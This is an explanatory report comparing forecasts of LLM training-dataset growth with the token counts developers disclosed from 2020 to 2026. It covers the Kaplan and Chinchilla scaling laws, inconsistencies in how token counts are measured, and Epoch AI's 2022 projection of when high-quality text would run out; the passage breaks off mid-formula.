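# Forecasts of training-dataset growth compared with the token counts AI developers disclosed, 2020 to 2026

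## Why anyone forecast the size of training datasets

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text, one small piece at a time, by processing a large collection of existing text called its training dataset. These datasets grew quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion pieces of text in 2020, and the European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that develop such models, used examples trained on 36 trillion. The amount of text people have written grows much more slowly, so researchers asked how large the datasets would become and when they would reach the limit of the text that exists. Answering these questions requires some vocabulary and two empirical laws, which made it possible to calculate dataset sizes years ahead.

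### What goes into a training run

Most of the text goes into pre-training. The developer feeds in passages, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training software compares this prediction with the piece that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct piece slightly more probable. The average error over many predictions is the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any comparable model before it. Fine-tuning, which later adapts a model to a particular task, needed far less material, which the paper put at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

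A token is a word or a fragment of one. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that a token averages around 0.8 of an English word in large samples, so GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 240 billion words. They also warn against confusing the number of tokens in a dataset with the number a model processes during training. The two differ whenever the developer uses the same text more than once. In an extreme example from the European Commission, the developer of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained it on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or full passes through the data, for a training total of about 10 trillion tokens.

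Training costs arithmetic, and the unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a short derivation of how many FLOP a run needs. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4. With N for the number of parameters, D for the tokens seen and C for the total compute, this gives

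C ≈ 6ND.

For GPT-3, the product is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula in this form suits dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model holds many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that typically sends each token to only one or two of them (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). The computer must keep all the experts in memory but does arithmetic only for the chosen ones. A model can therefore have hundreds of billions of parameters and need no more computation per token than a much smaller dense model. For mixtures of experts, N in the formula is the number of active parameters,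 those that a single token uses.

### The first law: spend on size

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between model size and training data. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. Large runs cost too much to repeat, so developers use scaling laws to estimate the best split beforehand. Researchers derive these laws by training many small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve to larger runs.

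Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls along smooth power laws as models, datasets and compute grow. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, while the number of tokens grew only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times more compute, the best model would be about 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times more tokens.

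Developers largely acted as if that were right. The paper includes a formula for the number of tokens an efficient training run should use. For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives roughly 300 billion, which is what OpenAI used. Two years later, token counts had hardly changed. Gopher, a model from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion.

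Under this law, hardly anyone had reason to forecast dataset sizes, because a thousandfold increase in compute would have called for only six or seven times more text, or about 2 trillion tokens starting from GPT-3. But Kaplan and colleagues noted in the same paper that two of their equations contradict each other far beyond the scale of their experiments. The loss predicted from the added compute falls below the lowest loss achievable with a dataset that grows so slowly. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws had to break down at or before that point.

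### The second law and the Chinchilla test

DeepMind researchers published the revision in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small for the budget lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text. Third, they fitted a single equation to all the final losses.

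All three indicated that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. A developer with ten times as much compute would then use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The gap between this and the earlier advice widens with scale. With ten thousand times as much compute, the developer would use 11 or 12 times as much text under the 2020 law and 100 times as much under the 2022 law.

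Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attribute the earlier study's different result mainly to its learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training software makes smaller and smaller corrections as a run goes on. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all models and estimated how a shorter run would have done from the loss partway through a longer one. But a run stopped early has not had its final small corrections, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to be short. Short runs on little data therefore seemed less effective than they are, which by DeepMind's account contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The earlier study's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, many of them below 100 million parameters.

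DeepMind then tested the new law directly. For the compute used to train Gopher, the three methods recommended a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

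The two runs also differed in their optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and in the numerical precision of the stored values. DeepMind's check on a 680-million-parameter model shows that the newer setup clearly helps by itself, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from it. The team also had only these two runs at large scale, and none in between. Still, a lead this large for a model four times smaller, at about the same compute, was hard to attribute to a better optimiser alone, and the small-scale evidence also favoured the new law. In a separate comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a model sized by the new law outperformed one sized by Kaplan's law.

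Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that became the rule of thumb. The ratio describes how to reach a given loss with the least training compute. A developer who expects heavy use of the finished model may go well above 20, because a smaller model trained on more tokens takes less compute to run.

With this rule, anyone who had a forecast of training compute could now forecast training data too. If D = 20N and C = 6ND, then D is the square root of 20C/6. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP gives 1.4 trillion tokens, as expected. GPT-3's budget gives about 1 trillion, more than three times what OpenAI had used. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP gives 18 trillion.

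### From the law to the worry

The quantities that came out of this were large. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how many tokens models of various sizes would need to be compute-optimal, meaning that the split between size and data gives the lowest loss for the compute:

| Parameters | Tokens, first method | Tokens, second method | Tokens, third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
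| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

DeepMind was already reusing parts of its own collection, MassiveText. Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took 1.24 passes through the main web portion and 3.4 through Wikipedia, but used only a fifth of the news articles and a smaller share of the computer code. Dividing the tokens drawn from each portion by the number of passes, and adding the results, gives roughly 2.3 trillion tokens for the whole collection. Even a model the size of GPT-3 would have needed more text than that under the new rule.

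In July 2022 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist drew out the consequence in a post titled "chinchilla's wild implications". The post was widely read, and Villalobos and colleagues cite it for the argument that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck for machine learning. It relied on the equation from DeepMind's third method:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here L is the loss. The first term is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. For Gopher, the size penalty is 0.052 and the data penalty is 0.251, nearly five times as much. If DeepMind had made Gopher infinitely large but kept the same 300 billion tokens, the second term would have vanished and the loss would have been 1.941. Chinchilla, which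 has 70 billion parameters, has a lower predicted loss of 1.937. By these estimates, no increase in size could have made up for Gopher's lack of training text, so a developer who wanted better models had to find more text.

That last comparison is fragile because the margin is under 0.005 and the published exponents have only two decimals. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) also found a deeper problem after reconstructing part of DeepMind's data from the plots in its paper and fitting the equation again. The published values matched the data poorly, and their error margins were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs, when DeepMind had about 400. The values also contradicted the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The last column of the table shows 4.1 trillion tokens for 67 billion parameters, or about 61 tokens per parameter.

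With the corrected values, Gopher's data penalty falls to 0.132, against a size penalty of 0.050. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.949, lower than Chinchilla's 1.974. The corrected values therefore don't support the strongest version of the argument, that text had become the absolute limit on quality. But Gopher was still short of data much more than of parameters, and this weaker claim is the one that matters for forecasting. Like DeepMind's first two methods, the corrected equation implies that tokens should grow about as fast as parameters. Those two methods already put the requirement in the table's last row above 200 trillion tokens.

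Neither the law nor the post established how much time was left before data ran out. All of DeepMind's scaling runs used less than one epoch of data, so the law was of little use for predicting how far developers could get by repeating text. It also did not include an estimate of the stock of human writing. The concern nevertheless reached the heads of AI companies. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI systems. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues were still telling students that high-quality human text on the internet was rapidly running out.

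Predicting when training text will run short requires estimates of how much usable text exists and how fast datasets are growing. Villalobos and other researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, made both estimates in 2022 and again in 2024. Their projections of dataset growth can now be checked against published token counts.

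## What a reported token count measures

Published token counts do not all measure the same thing, which matters when they are used to test a forecast. A count may cover the tokens in a dataset or the tokens processed in training, and it may or may not include images or text written by another model. Some popular tables also convert tokens to words, but only for certain models. Most of these choices change a count by less than a factor of two, but their effects can compound.

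### GPT-3: one run, several sizes

Brown and colleagues list five sources of text for GPT-3, with the size of each and the number of passes the training software made through it. OpenAI sampled them unevenly on purpose. It drew more often on the sources it considered better, and accepted a little overfitting to the repeated text in exchange. Multiplying sizes by passes gives the last two columns here, in billions of tokens:

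| Source | Size | Passes | Tokens seen | Distinct tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 0.44 | 180 | 180 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 2.9 | 55 | 19 |
| Books1 | 12 | 1.9 | 23 | 12 |
| Books2 | 55 | 0.43 | 24 | 24 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3.4 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 499 | | 292 | 238 |

OpenAI reported training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats. Multiplying each dataset's size by its reported number of passes gives a smaller total, partly because of rounding and partly because the paper's figures for WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, are inconsistent. The paper lists WebText2 as 22% of the training mix, which would be 66 billion tokens, or 3.5 passes through the dataset, but it reports 2.9 passes.

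The collection contains many more tokens than the training run used, because training stopped before the model had seen half of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The last column includes only tokens the model saw and counts each of them once. It assumes that the software went through all of a source before repeating any passage from it.

Epoch AI's public table of models lists yet another figure for GPT-3, 3.7 × 10¹¹. The figure comes from its guide *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, which adds up the five sources and multiplies the total of 499 billion tokens by 0.75 words per token to get 374 billion words. That is a fair estimate of the number of words in OpenAI's collection, but it does not fit the definition in *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes* (Villalobos and Ho, 2022), the study of past growth behind the first forecast. That definition counts the unique data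 points *seen during training*, which for GPT-3 comes to 238 billion tokens or about 179 billion words, less than half the table's figure.

### Repeated text

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* tells contributors to record the number of distinct data points, without multiplying by the number of epochs. But developers rarely publish how many times a model saw each source, so the distinct count is often based on the total tokens seen and an assumption about repetition. For Qwen-72B, which Alibaba released in 2023, the notes in a later version of Epoch AI's data read: "Assuming not trained for multiple epochs."

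Chinchilla's row also lists exactly one pass and 1.4 trillion tokens, although DeepMind repeated parts of its collection. So Epoch AI counted the whole collection for GPT-3 but the tokens seen in training for Chinchilla, which understates the growth between them. The two listed values, 3.7 × 10¹¹ and 1.4 × 10¹², differ by a factor of 3.8. Tokens seen rose by a factor of 4.7, from 300 billion to 1.4 trillion, and the collections grew by a factor of 4.6, from 499 billion to about 2.3 trillion.

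For LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from 2023, Epoch AI did try to correct the count, from 1.4 trillion tokens seen to 1.34 trillion distinct tokens. The arithmetic in the note is wrong because it multiplies the number of gigabytes by 200 million, which Epoch AI's guide gives as the number of *words* in a gigabyte of English, and then treats the result as tokens. Dividing 1.4 trillion tokens by these 1.05 trillion words gives 1.34, which is the number of tokens per word, not a count of distinct tokens. The answer is close to correct by luck, since the same row gives an average of 1.09 passes, and 1.4 trillion divided by 1.09 is 1.28 trillion.

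How much repeated data could inflate a token count depends on the developer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers typically make one to four passes over their data, so the number of tokens seen could be up to four times the number of distinct tokens. The larger open models tend to need a smaller correction. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B for about 1.5 passes, so its 6 trillion tokens seen correspond to about 4 trillion distinct ones.

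### Words, tokens and tokenizers

Epoch AI originally counted words because the size of a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while words in other languages stay split into several tokens.

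*Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which infers a tokenizer's training data from the tokenizer itself, estimates that the text sample used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English. OpenAI reused that tokenizer for GPT-3. The paper estimates that the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer (2024) was 39% non-English, and this tokenizer encodes non-English text in fewer tokens than the earlier one.

The choice of tokenizer hardly matters for ordinary English prose. Villalobos and colleagues ran three older tokenizers on a thousand web pages and got averages of 621 to 653 tokens per page, a spread of 5%. They conclude from this and similar tests that the number of tokens per word is roughly independent of the tokenizer. They found larger differences for other kinds of text. On computer code from GitHub, GPT-2's tokenizer averages 2.53 characters per token and GPT-4's averages 3.78, so the older one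 needs about 50% more tokens for the same amount of code. The gap between GPT-4's tokenizer and that of Cohere's Command R+ model is just as large on modern Chinese poetry. As datasets have come to include more code and more languages, the amount of text per token has become less consistent.

Word counts are also imprecise. Chinese has no spaces between words, so Epoch AI's guide relies on dictionaries to identify them. It assumes one word per token for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 0.75 for English, German and Spanish, and describes these values as "mainly guesstimates" that need only produce the right order of magnitude. Skywork-13B, a Chinese model, was trained on 3.18 trillion tokens, about half of them English and half Chinese. Epoch AI converts this to 2.78 trillion words. Applying the English rate to all the tokens would give 2.39 trillion.

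File sizes are an even less reliable measure of how much text a dataset contains. After filtering, OpenAI had 570 gigabytes of Common Crawl text, which it equated with about 400 billion tokens. That is 1.4 bytes per token, whereas an English token averages about four characters of one byte each. The 570 gigabytes are presumably compressed, as the 45 terabytes before filtering were. Applying the rule of 200 million words per gigabyte to the file size would give 114 billion words, compared with 300 billion from the token count.

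### The mixed units in Epoch AI's table

GPT-3's entry is in words and many later ones are in tokens. Epoch AI's table labels the column "datapoints", which hides the difference, but the developers' own counts reveal it. Here are ten of the entries, in trillions:

| Model | Published | Value in the table | Tokens | Unit of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 | 0.50 | words |
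| Gopher | December 2021 | 0.30 | 0.30 | tokens |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 0.58 | 0.77 | words |
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 1.5 | 2.0 | words |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2.0 | 2.0 | tokens |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 2.6 | 3.5 | words |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 9.0 | 12 | words |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | 15 | tokens |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 6.8 | 9.0 | words |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 18 | tokens |

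The token figure for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, comes from the table's compute column. Dividing 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six and by the number of parameters gives 770 billion tokens, and three quarters of that is the listed 5.8 × 10¹¹. The mismatch is clearest in the two Llama 2 rows, where the smaller model appears to have had a quarter less data even though Meta trained both sizes on the same 2 trillion tokens.

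The data don't switch neatly from words to tokens, since Gopher already has a value in tokens in 2021 and Nemotron-4 still has one in words in 2024. But no value after Nemotron-4's is clearly in words. NVIDIA published that model on 14 June 2024, and Epoch AI revised its guidance on dataset sizes five days later, according to its changelog. The changelog doesn't mention a new unit, though the timing suggests one. The later version of the data gives Falcon-180B, DBRX and Nemotron-4 in tokens.

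A trend line is somewhat too steep if its early values are in words and its later ones in tokens. The listed values grow by a factor of 40 over the 3.9 years from GPT-3 to Llama 3, or 2.6 times a year. If GPT-3 is counted in tokens, at 499 billion, the increase is thirtyfold, or 2.4 times a year. Over fifteen years, the same one-time increase of a third from switching units would add only about 2% a year, so it cannot explain large disagreements between published growth rates. Mixing units distorts comparisons of individual models more. For example, Nemotron-4 ranks just below Qwen2-72B, which is listed at 7.0 trillion, although NVIDIA used 9 trillion tokens for Nemotron-4.

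Other publications have repeated the confusion between words and tokens. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which republishes the figures, describes a language data point as a token in one passage and as a word in another. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the investment firm BOND, plots Epoch AI's dataset sizes as "Number of Words" on one page and labels them "Tokens" on another.

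### Images and video

There is no fixed rate for converting images into text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite one estimate that an image contains at least as much information as about three text tokens, but the encoders that feed images to a model often turn each one into hundreds of tokens. They use 30, the geometric middle. A billion images could count as 3 billion tokens, 30 billion or several hundred billion. This is the widest range of any counting choice discussed here, and a developer who adds up what the model processed will report a figure near the top of it. Epoch AI's older convention undercounts images by treating a captioned image as a single data point, so Google's PaLI, which learned from images and text together, is listed at 1.6 billion in the same column as Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

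Meta trained its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, on a mixture of text, images and video. Epoch AI's table lists 30 trillion tokens for all three models, but Meta's own figures are about 40 trillion for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick. The table's compute column supports Meta's figures, since dividing each model's listed compute by six times its 17 billion active parameters gives the same totals. The 30 trillion is probably the size of the shared collection, in which case Scout went through it about 1.3 times and Maverick went through about 70% of it. Without a breakdown by type, the amount of text is unknown, so comparing Scout's 40 trillion with another developer's text-only count of 36 trillion can't show which developer used more text.

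### Later stages of training

Developers also differ in which stages of training they count. Fine-tuning adds little to the total. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, Epoch AI adds 13 billion fine-tuning tokens to 366 billion from pre-training, an increase of under 4%. DeepSeek's count of 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model covers only pre-training, not the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed.

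Stages within pre-training matter more. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three for Alibaba's Qwen3 models: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, and hundreds of billions from long documents, which extended the amount of text the models could take in at once. Counting only the first stage would lower the reported total of 36 trillion by about a sixth. There is a smaller ambiguity in the count for Nemotron-4, which NVIDIA trained on 8 trillion tokens and then on 1 trillion more. Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion was new text or repeated some of the earlier text.

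When a developer builds a new model on an old one, including the old model's training tokens can double the count. Moonshot AI trained the base version of Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then made Kimi K2.5 by training that model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and visual data. Kimi K2.5's count is therefore about 15 trillion without the earlier training, or about 30.5 trillion with it.

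### Text that models wrote

AI models produced some of the tokens in recent datasets. The Qwen team doubled its dataset from 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, and two of the sources it names are output from its own models. For the first source, a model that reads images extracted text from a large number of PDF documents and a language model cleaned it up, which added trillions of tokens. For the second, three Qwen2.5 models wrote textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code snippets, which also added trillions of tokens.

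The report gives no exact figure for either. If "trillions" means at least two, model-written text makes up at least 5.6% of Qwen3's total, and the share could be several times higher. The PDF text is harder to classify because people wrote it, but two models had processed the wording before it reached Qwen3. It seems reasonable to count it as human-written text that ordinary web scraping would have missed.

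A rewritten passage counts as distinct text because its wording is new, though most of its information was already in the dataset. Training on the original page a second time would not increase the distinct count. NVIDIA applied five rewriting prompts to web pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens for its Nemotron 3 Nano model. Moonshot also had a model rephrase some of the text for Kimi K2. Not all developers disclose how much of their training data is synthetic or rewritten, but the share can be large. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages together supplied 55% of the training tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4.

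AI-generated text should be counted when forecasting how large datasets will become, but not when forecasting when developers will run out of human writing, because Villalobos and colleagues treat it as a way around that limit. They mention that OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year.

### The definitions behind the two forecasts

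The 2022 forecast defines dataset size as the number of unique words on which a developer trains a model. The 2024 forecast defines it as the number of tokens in the dataset, rather than the number the model processes during training. Most developers publish the number of tokens processed, which matches neither definition.

The forecasts also do not keep strictly to their own definitions. Each includes a projection that derives the amount of data from expected compute. The 2024 version uses the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which counts all the tokens a model processes, including repeats. A developer that made four passes over its data would reach the projected value with a quarter as much distinct text. Tokens seen are therefore a better match than distinct tokens for this half of the 2024 forecast.

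The comparisons that follow are in tokens. Epoch AI's guide multiplied English tokens by 0.75 to get words, so this report divides the 2022 forecast's word counts by 0.75 to get tokens (1.33 tokens per word). 2 trillion words become 2.67 trillion tokens. At the 0.8 words per token that Villalobos and colleagues measured in 2024, the result would be 2.5 trillion, or 6% less.

The standard figure for developers is the total number of tokens a model sees across all stages of pre-training, including repeats and synthetic text but excluding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By this measure, GPT-3's count is 300 billion and Qwen3's is 36 trillion. Totals that include images or video, such as Llama 4's, need a separate label. This standard slightly favours developers' figures in comparisons with forecasts of distinct text, because counting repeats can only raise the total.

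## The 2022 projection and what it implied for later years

Villalobos and five colleagues published the first of the two forecasts in November 2022. They projected the growth of language datasets in two ways, from past dataset sizes and from expected computing power, and estimated when each curve would reach the amount of text available. They plotted the curves but didn't print yearly values, so readers have to recalculate the figure for a particular date from the inputs.

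### The growth rate and the starting point

The data came from an earlier study by Villalobos and Ho, which collected the training dataset sizes of more than 200 notable models, 79 of them language models. A model counted as notable if its paper had over 1,000 citations, or if the model advanced the state of the art, was historically important, or was in important use. Between 1990 and 2022, the language datasets grew by about seven orders of magnitude.

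Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend in which dataset size doubles every 15.8 months, with an interval of 11.2 to 20.9 months. This is growth of 69% a year (2^(12/15.8) = 1.69). The ends of the interval correspond to 110% and 49% a year.

This trend describes dataset growth for the typical notable model, but the projection started from the largest dataset its authors knew of. That is valid only if the largest datasets grow at the same rate as typical ones. The earlier study also found signs of faster growth after 2014, though its authors thought they had too few models to be confident. If the acceleration was real, a trend fitted to three decades of data would underestimate growth in the 2020s.

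As of October 2022, the largest dataset had about 2 trillion words and belonged to FLAN, a Google model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports that FLAN was made by fine-tuning an existing model with 137 billion parameters, which had been pre-trained on 2.49 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is 1.87 trillion words, the figure in the earlier study, which the forecast rounds up to 2 trillion. Converting the rounded figure back to tokens at 0.75 would overshoot Google's count by 7%, so the token values below use 0.8 words per token, which gives 2.5 trillion.

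Google trained the existing model, the pre-trained version of the dialogue system LaMDA, on only part of this text. *LaMDA* (2022) lists 3 million training steps of 256,000 tokens each, or about 0.8 trillion tokens, which is less than a third of the collection. The compute reported for the run implies even fewer, about 430 billion. As with GPT-3, Epoch AI had counted the text collected rather than the text used in training.

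### The compute-based curve

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues did not expect the historical trend to last. Their summary of the paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), explains that an abnormally large increase in compute over the previous decade had supported it. Their second curve therefore starts from a forecast of training compute and uses the Chinchilla law to find the best dataset size for each year.

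The compute forecast came from another Epoch AI projection. Training compute had been doubling about every six months since 2010, much faster than the historical doubling time of roughly 20 months associated with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. The researchers assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate because spending on training could not keep growing faster than the economy for long. They gave weights of 75%, 20% and 5% to scenarios in which the fast trend lasted about 8, 12 or 18 more years. Across 10,000 simulated paths, the median for the largest training run in 2025 was 10^25.90 FLOP, or about 7.9 × 10²⁵.

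With 20 tokens per parameter, the best dataset size is the square root of 20C/6:

√(20 × 7.9 × 10²⁵ / 6) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³.

The compute forecast for 2025 implies a training dataset of 16 trillion tokens. The ends of the forecast's interval, 10^25.33 and 10^26.14 FLOP, imply about 8 trillion and 21 trillion tokens.

In the compute-based projection, dataset size grows with the square root of compute. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year and the dataset doubles, which is faster than the historical trend of one doubling every 15.8 months. Once compute doubles only every 20 months, the dataset takes 40 months to double. The compute-based curve therefore rises faster than the historical one at first and more slowly later.

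### How much high-quality text there was

Neither curve could exceed the estimated stock of text. Once a projected dataset reaches this limit, it can grow only as fast as people produce new text. The paper estimates the stock separately for all text, which it calls low-quality, and for the better text that developers preferred.

The 2022 paper estimates the stock of low-quality text by combining five models, based on quantities such as recorded speech, the number of internet users and the size of Common Crawl. The combined median is 7.4 × 10¹⁴ words, or about 930 trillion tokens. The interval runs from 6.9 × 10¹³ to 7.1 × 10¹⁶ words, a factor of about a thousand. According to the paper, the upper end comes from the two least trustworthy models.

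The high-quality stock matters more for the 2020s because it is much smaller. "Will we run out of data?" had no direct measure of quality, so it relied on the choices of developers, who generally trained on books, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. The paper notes that all of this material had already passed some test of usefulness. Scientists review each other's papers, for example, and Reddit users vote on the links that lead to some of the web pages. The paper's working definition of high-quality data was data that had passed such a filter.

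The 2022 study looked at PaLM's dataset, DeepMind's MassiveText, and the Pile. *The Pile* (2021) describes the last of these as an English collection of 825 gibibytes from 22 sources. About half of the text in such datasets came from web pages and other user-generated content. Books made up 15–20%, scientific papers 10–20%, and code and news less than 10% each.

The authors estimated the supply of three of these kinds of text directly. Villalobos and colleagues describe the calculations in an appendix:

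| Source | Basis of the estimate | Words, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Digitised books | 10 to 30 million e-books of 100,000 words, averaged with an estimate from yearly publishing | 0.62 to 1.8 |
| Scientific papers | up to 170 million papers of 6,000 words | 0.6 to 1 |
| Code on GitHub | 21 to 65 terabytes, about a quarter of it source code | 0.32 to 4.2 |

Books, papers and code together come to between 1.5 trillion and 7 trillion words. The paper assumed that they would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, and scaled the total up to 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. This is about 11 trillion tokens, with a range of 6 trillion to 21 trillion. The paper projected that the stock of high-quality text would grow by 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

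So more than half of the estimate is web text that was not counted directly. The projection derived the amount of good web text from the amount of books, papers and code, on the assumption that future datasets would have a similar mix. But developers choose the mix for its effect on the model, regardless of the supply of each kind of text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, describes adjusting the proportions of MassiveText to get the best performance. The dataset table in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* shows how far the mix can differ from the supply. Code from GitHub takes up 29% of MassiveText's disk space but supplied 4% of Chinchilla's training tokens, while the main web portion takes up 18% and supplied 45%. A developer willing to use a larger share of web text would not have been bound by this limit.

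The estimate for books was probably also too low, and evidence of this was already public. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) used a larger, multilingual version of MassiveText with over 5 trillion tokens. The dataset's 20 million books contained 3.4 trillion tokens, or about 2.7 trillion words. Unless many of the books were duplicates, DeepMind had more text from books in 2021 than the forecast's upper estimate for all digitised books in 2022.

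Epoch AI later described the 2022 estimate of the stock of text as about 10 trillion tokens and raised it substantially in the revised forecast. With datasets growing by 69% a year and the stock by 4–5%, even twice as much text would have lasted only about 17 months longer.

### When the text would run out

The authors calculated a probability distribution for the date at which each projected dataset would become as large as each stock. These are the medians and 90% intervals, in decimal years:

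| Stock | Historical curve | Compute-based curve |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The two median dates for exhausting the stock of high-quality text are mid-2024 and early February 2024. The authors conclude in the abstract that the stock would probably run out before 2026. They count it as exhausted when a single dataset is as large as the entire stock. A developer could run short well before then because much of the text was private, expensive or hard to collect.

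The compute-based curve is ahead of the historical one in 2024 and behind it by the 2030s, which fits the order of the dates. But the date of 2040.5 does not follow from the published compute forecast. Its median values, at 20 tokens per parameter, would exhaust the low-quality stock in about 2033. The paper mentions scenarios in which spending on compute rises to as much as 1% of GDP, but the projection it cites does not model spending. The paper probably used a different version with slower growth in later years. The compute-based curve can therefore be rebuilt only roughly, which is a reason to use the historical curve for the main comparison.

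The 2022 paper lists several ways its projection could be wrong. Compute might grow more slowly than expected, or developers might find methods that need less data. Synthetic text could make the supply almost unlimited, though the paper describes its usefulness and cost as uncertain. Better automatic filters might extract good text from low-quality sources. Models trained on images and other media as well as text might have much more data.

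They also warn that scaling laws had been wrong before, but their example is inaccurate. They write that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended five times as much data for every tenfold increase in compute, and that the Chinchilla study lowered this to three times. Kaplan and colleagues had actually recommended a fivefold increase in model size and only 1.8 times as much data, so the Chinchilla study raised the need for text. The general warning still holds, but this history gave no reason to expect that the next correction would reduce demand.

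In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues call the assumptions behind all their dates unrealistic, because the dates require current trends to continue with no major gains in data efficiency. They gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. To get this figure, they polled some of Epoch AI's staff and took the geometric mean of the answers, which gives low answers more influence than an ordinary average does.

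The 2022 paper projected that high-quality text would almost certainly run out before 2027 if trends continued, but its authors also expected developers to adapt. Unlabelled data had never been scarce before, so they thought there were probably many easy improvements that nobody had yet had a reason to make.

### The historical curve in tokens

Without the limit on the stock, the historical curve is a simple formula. With t as the number of months since October 2022, the projected dataset size in trillions of tokens is

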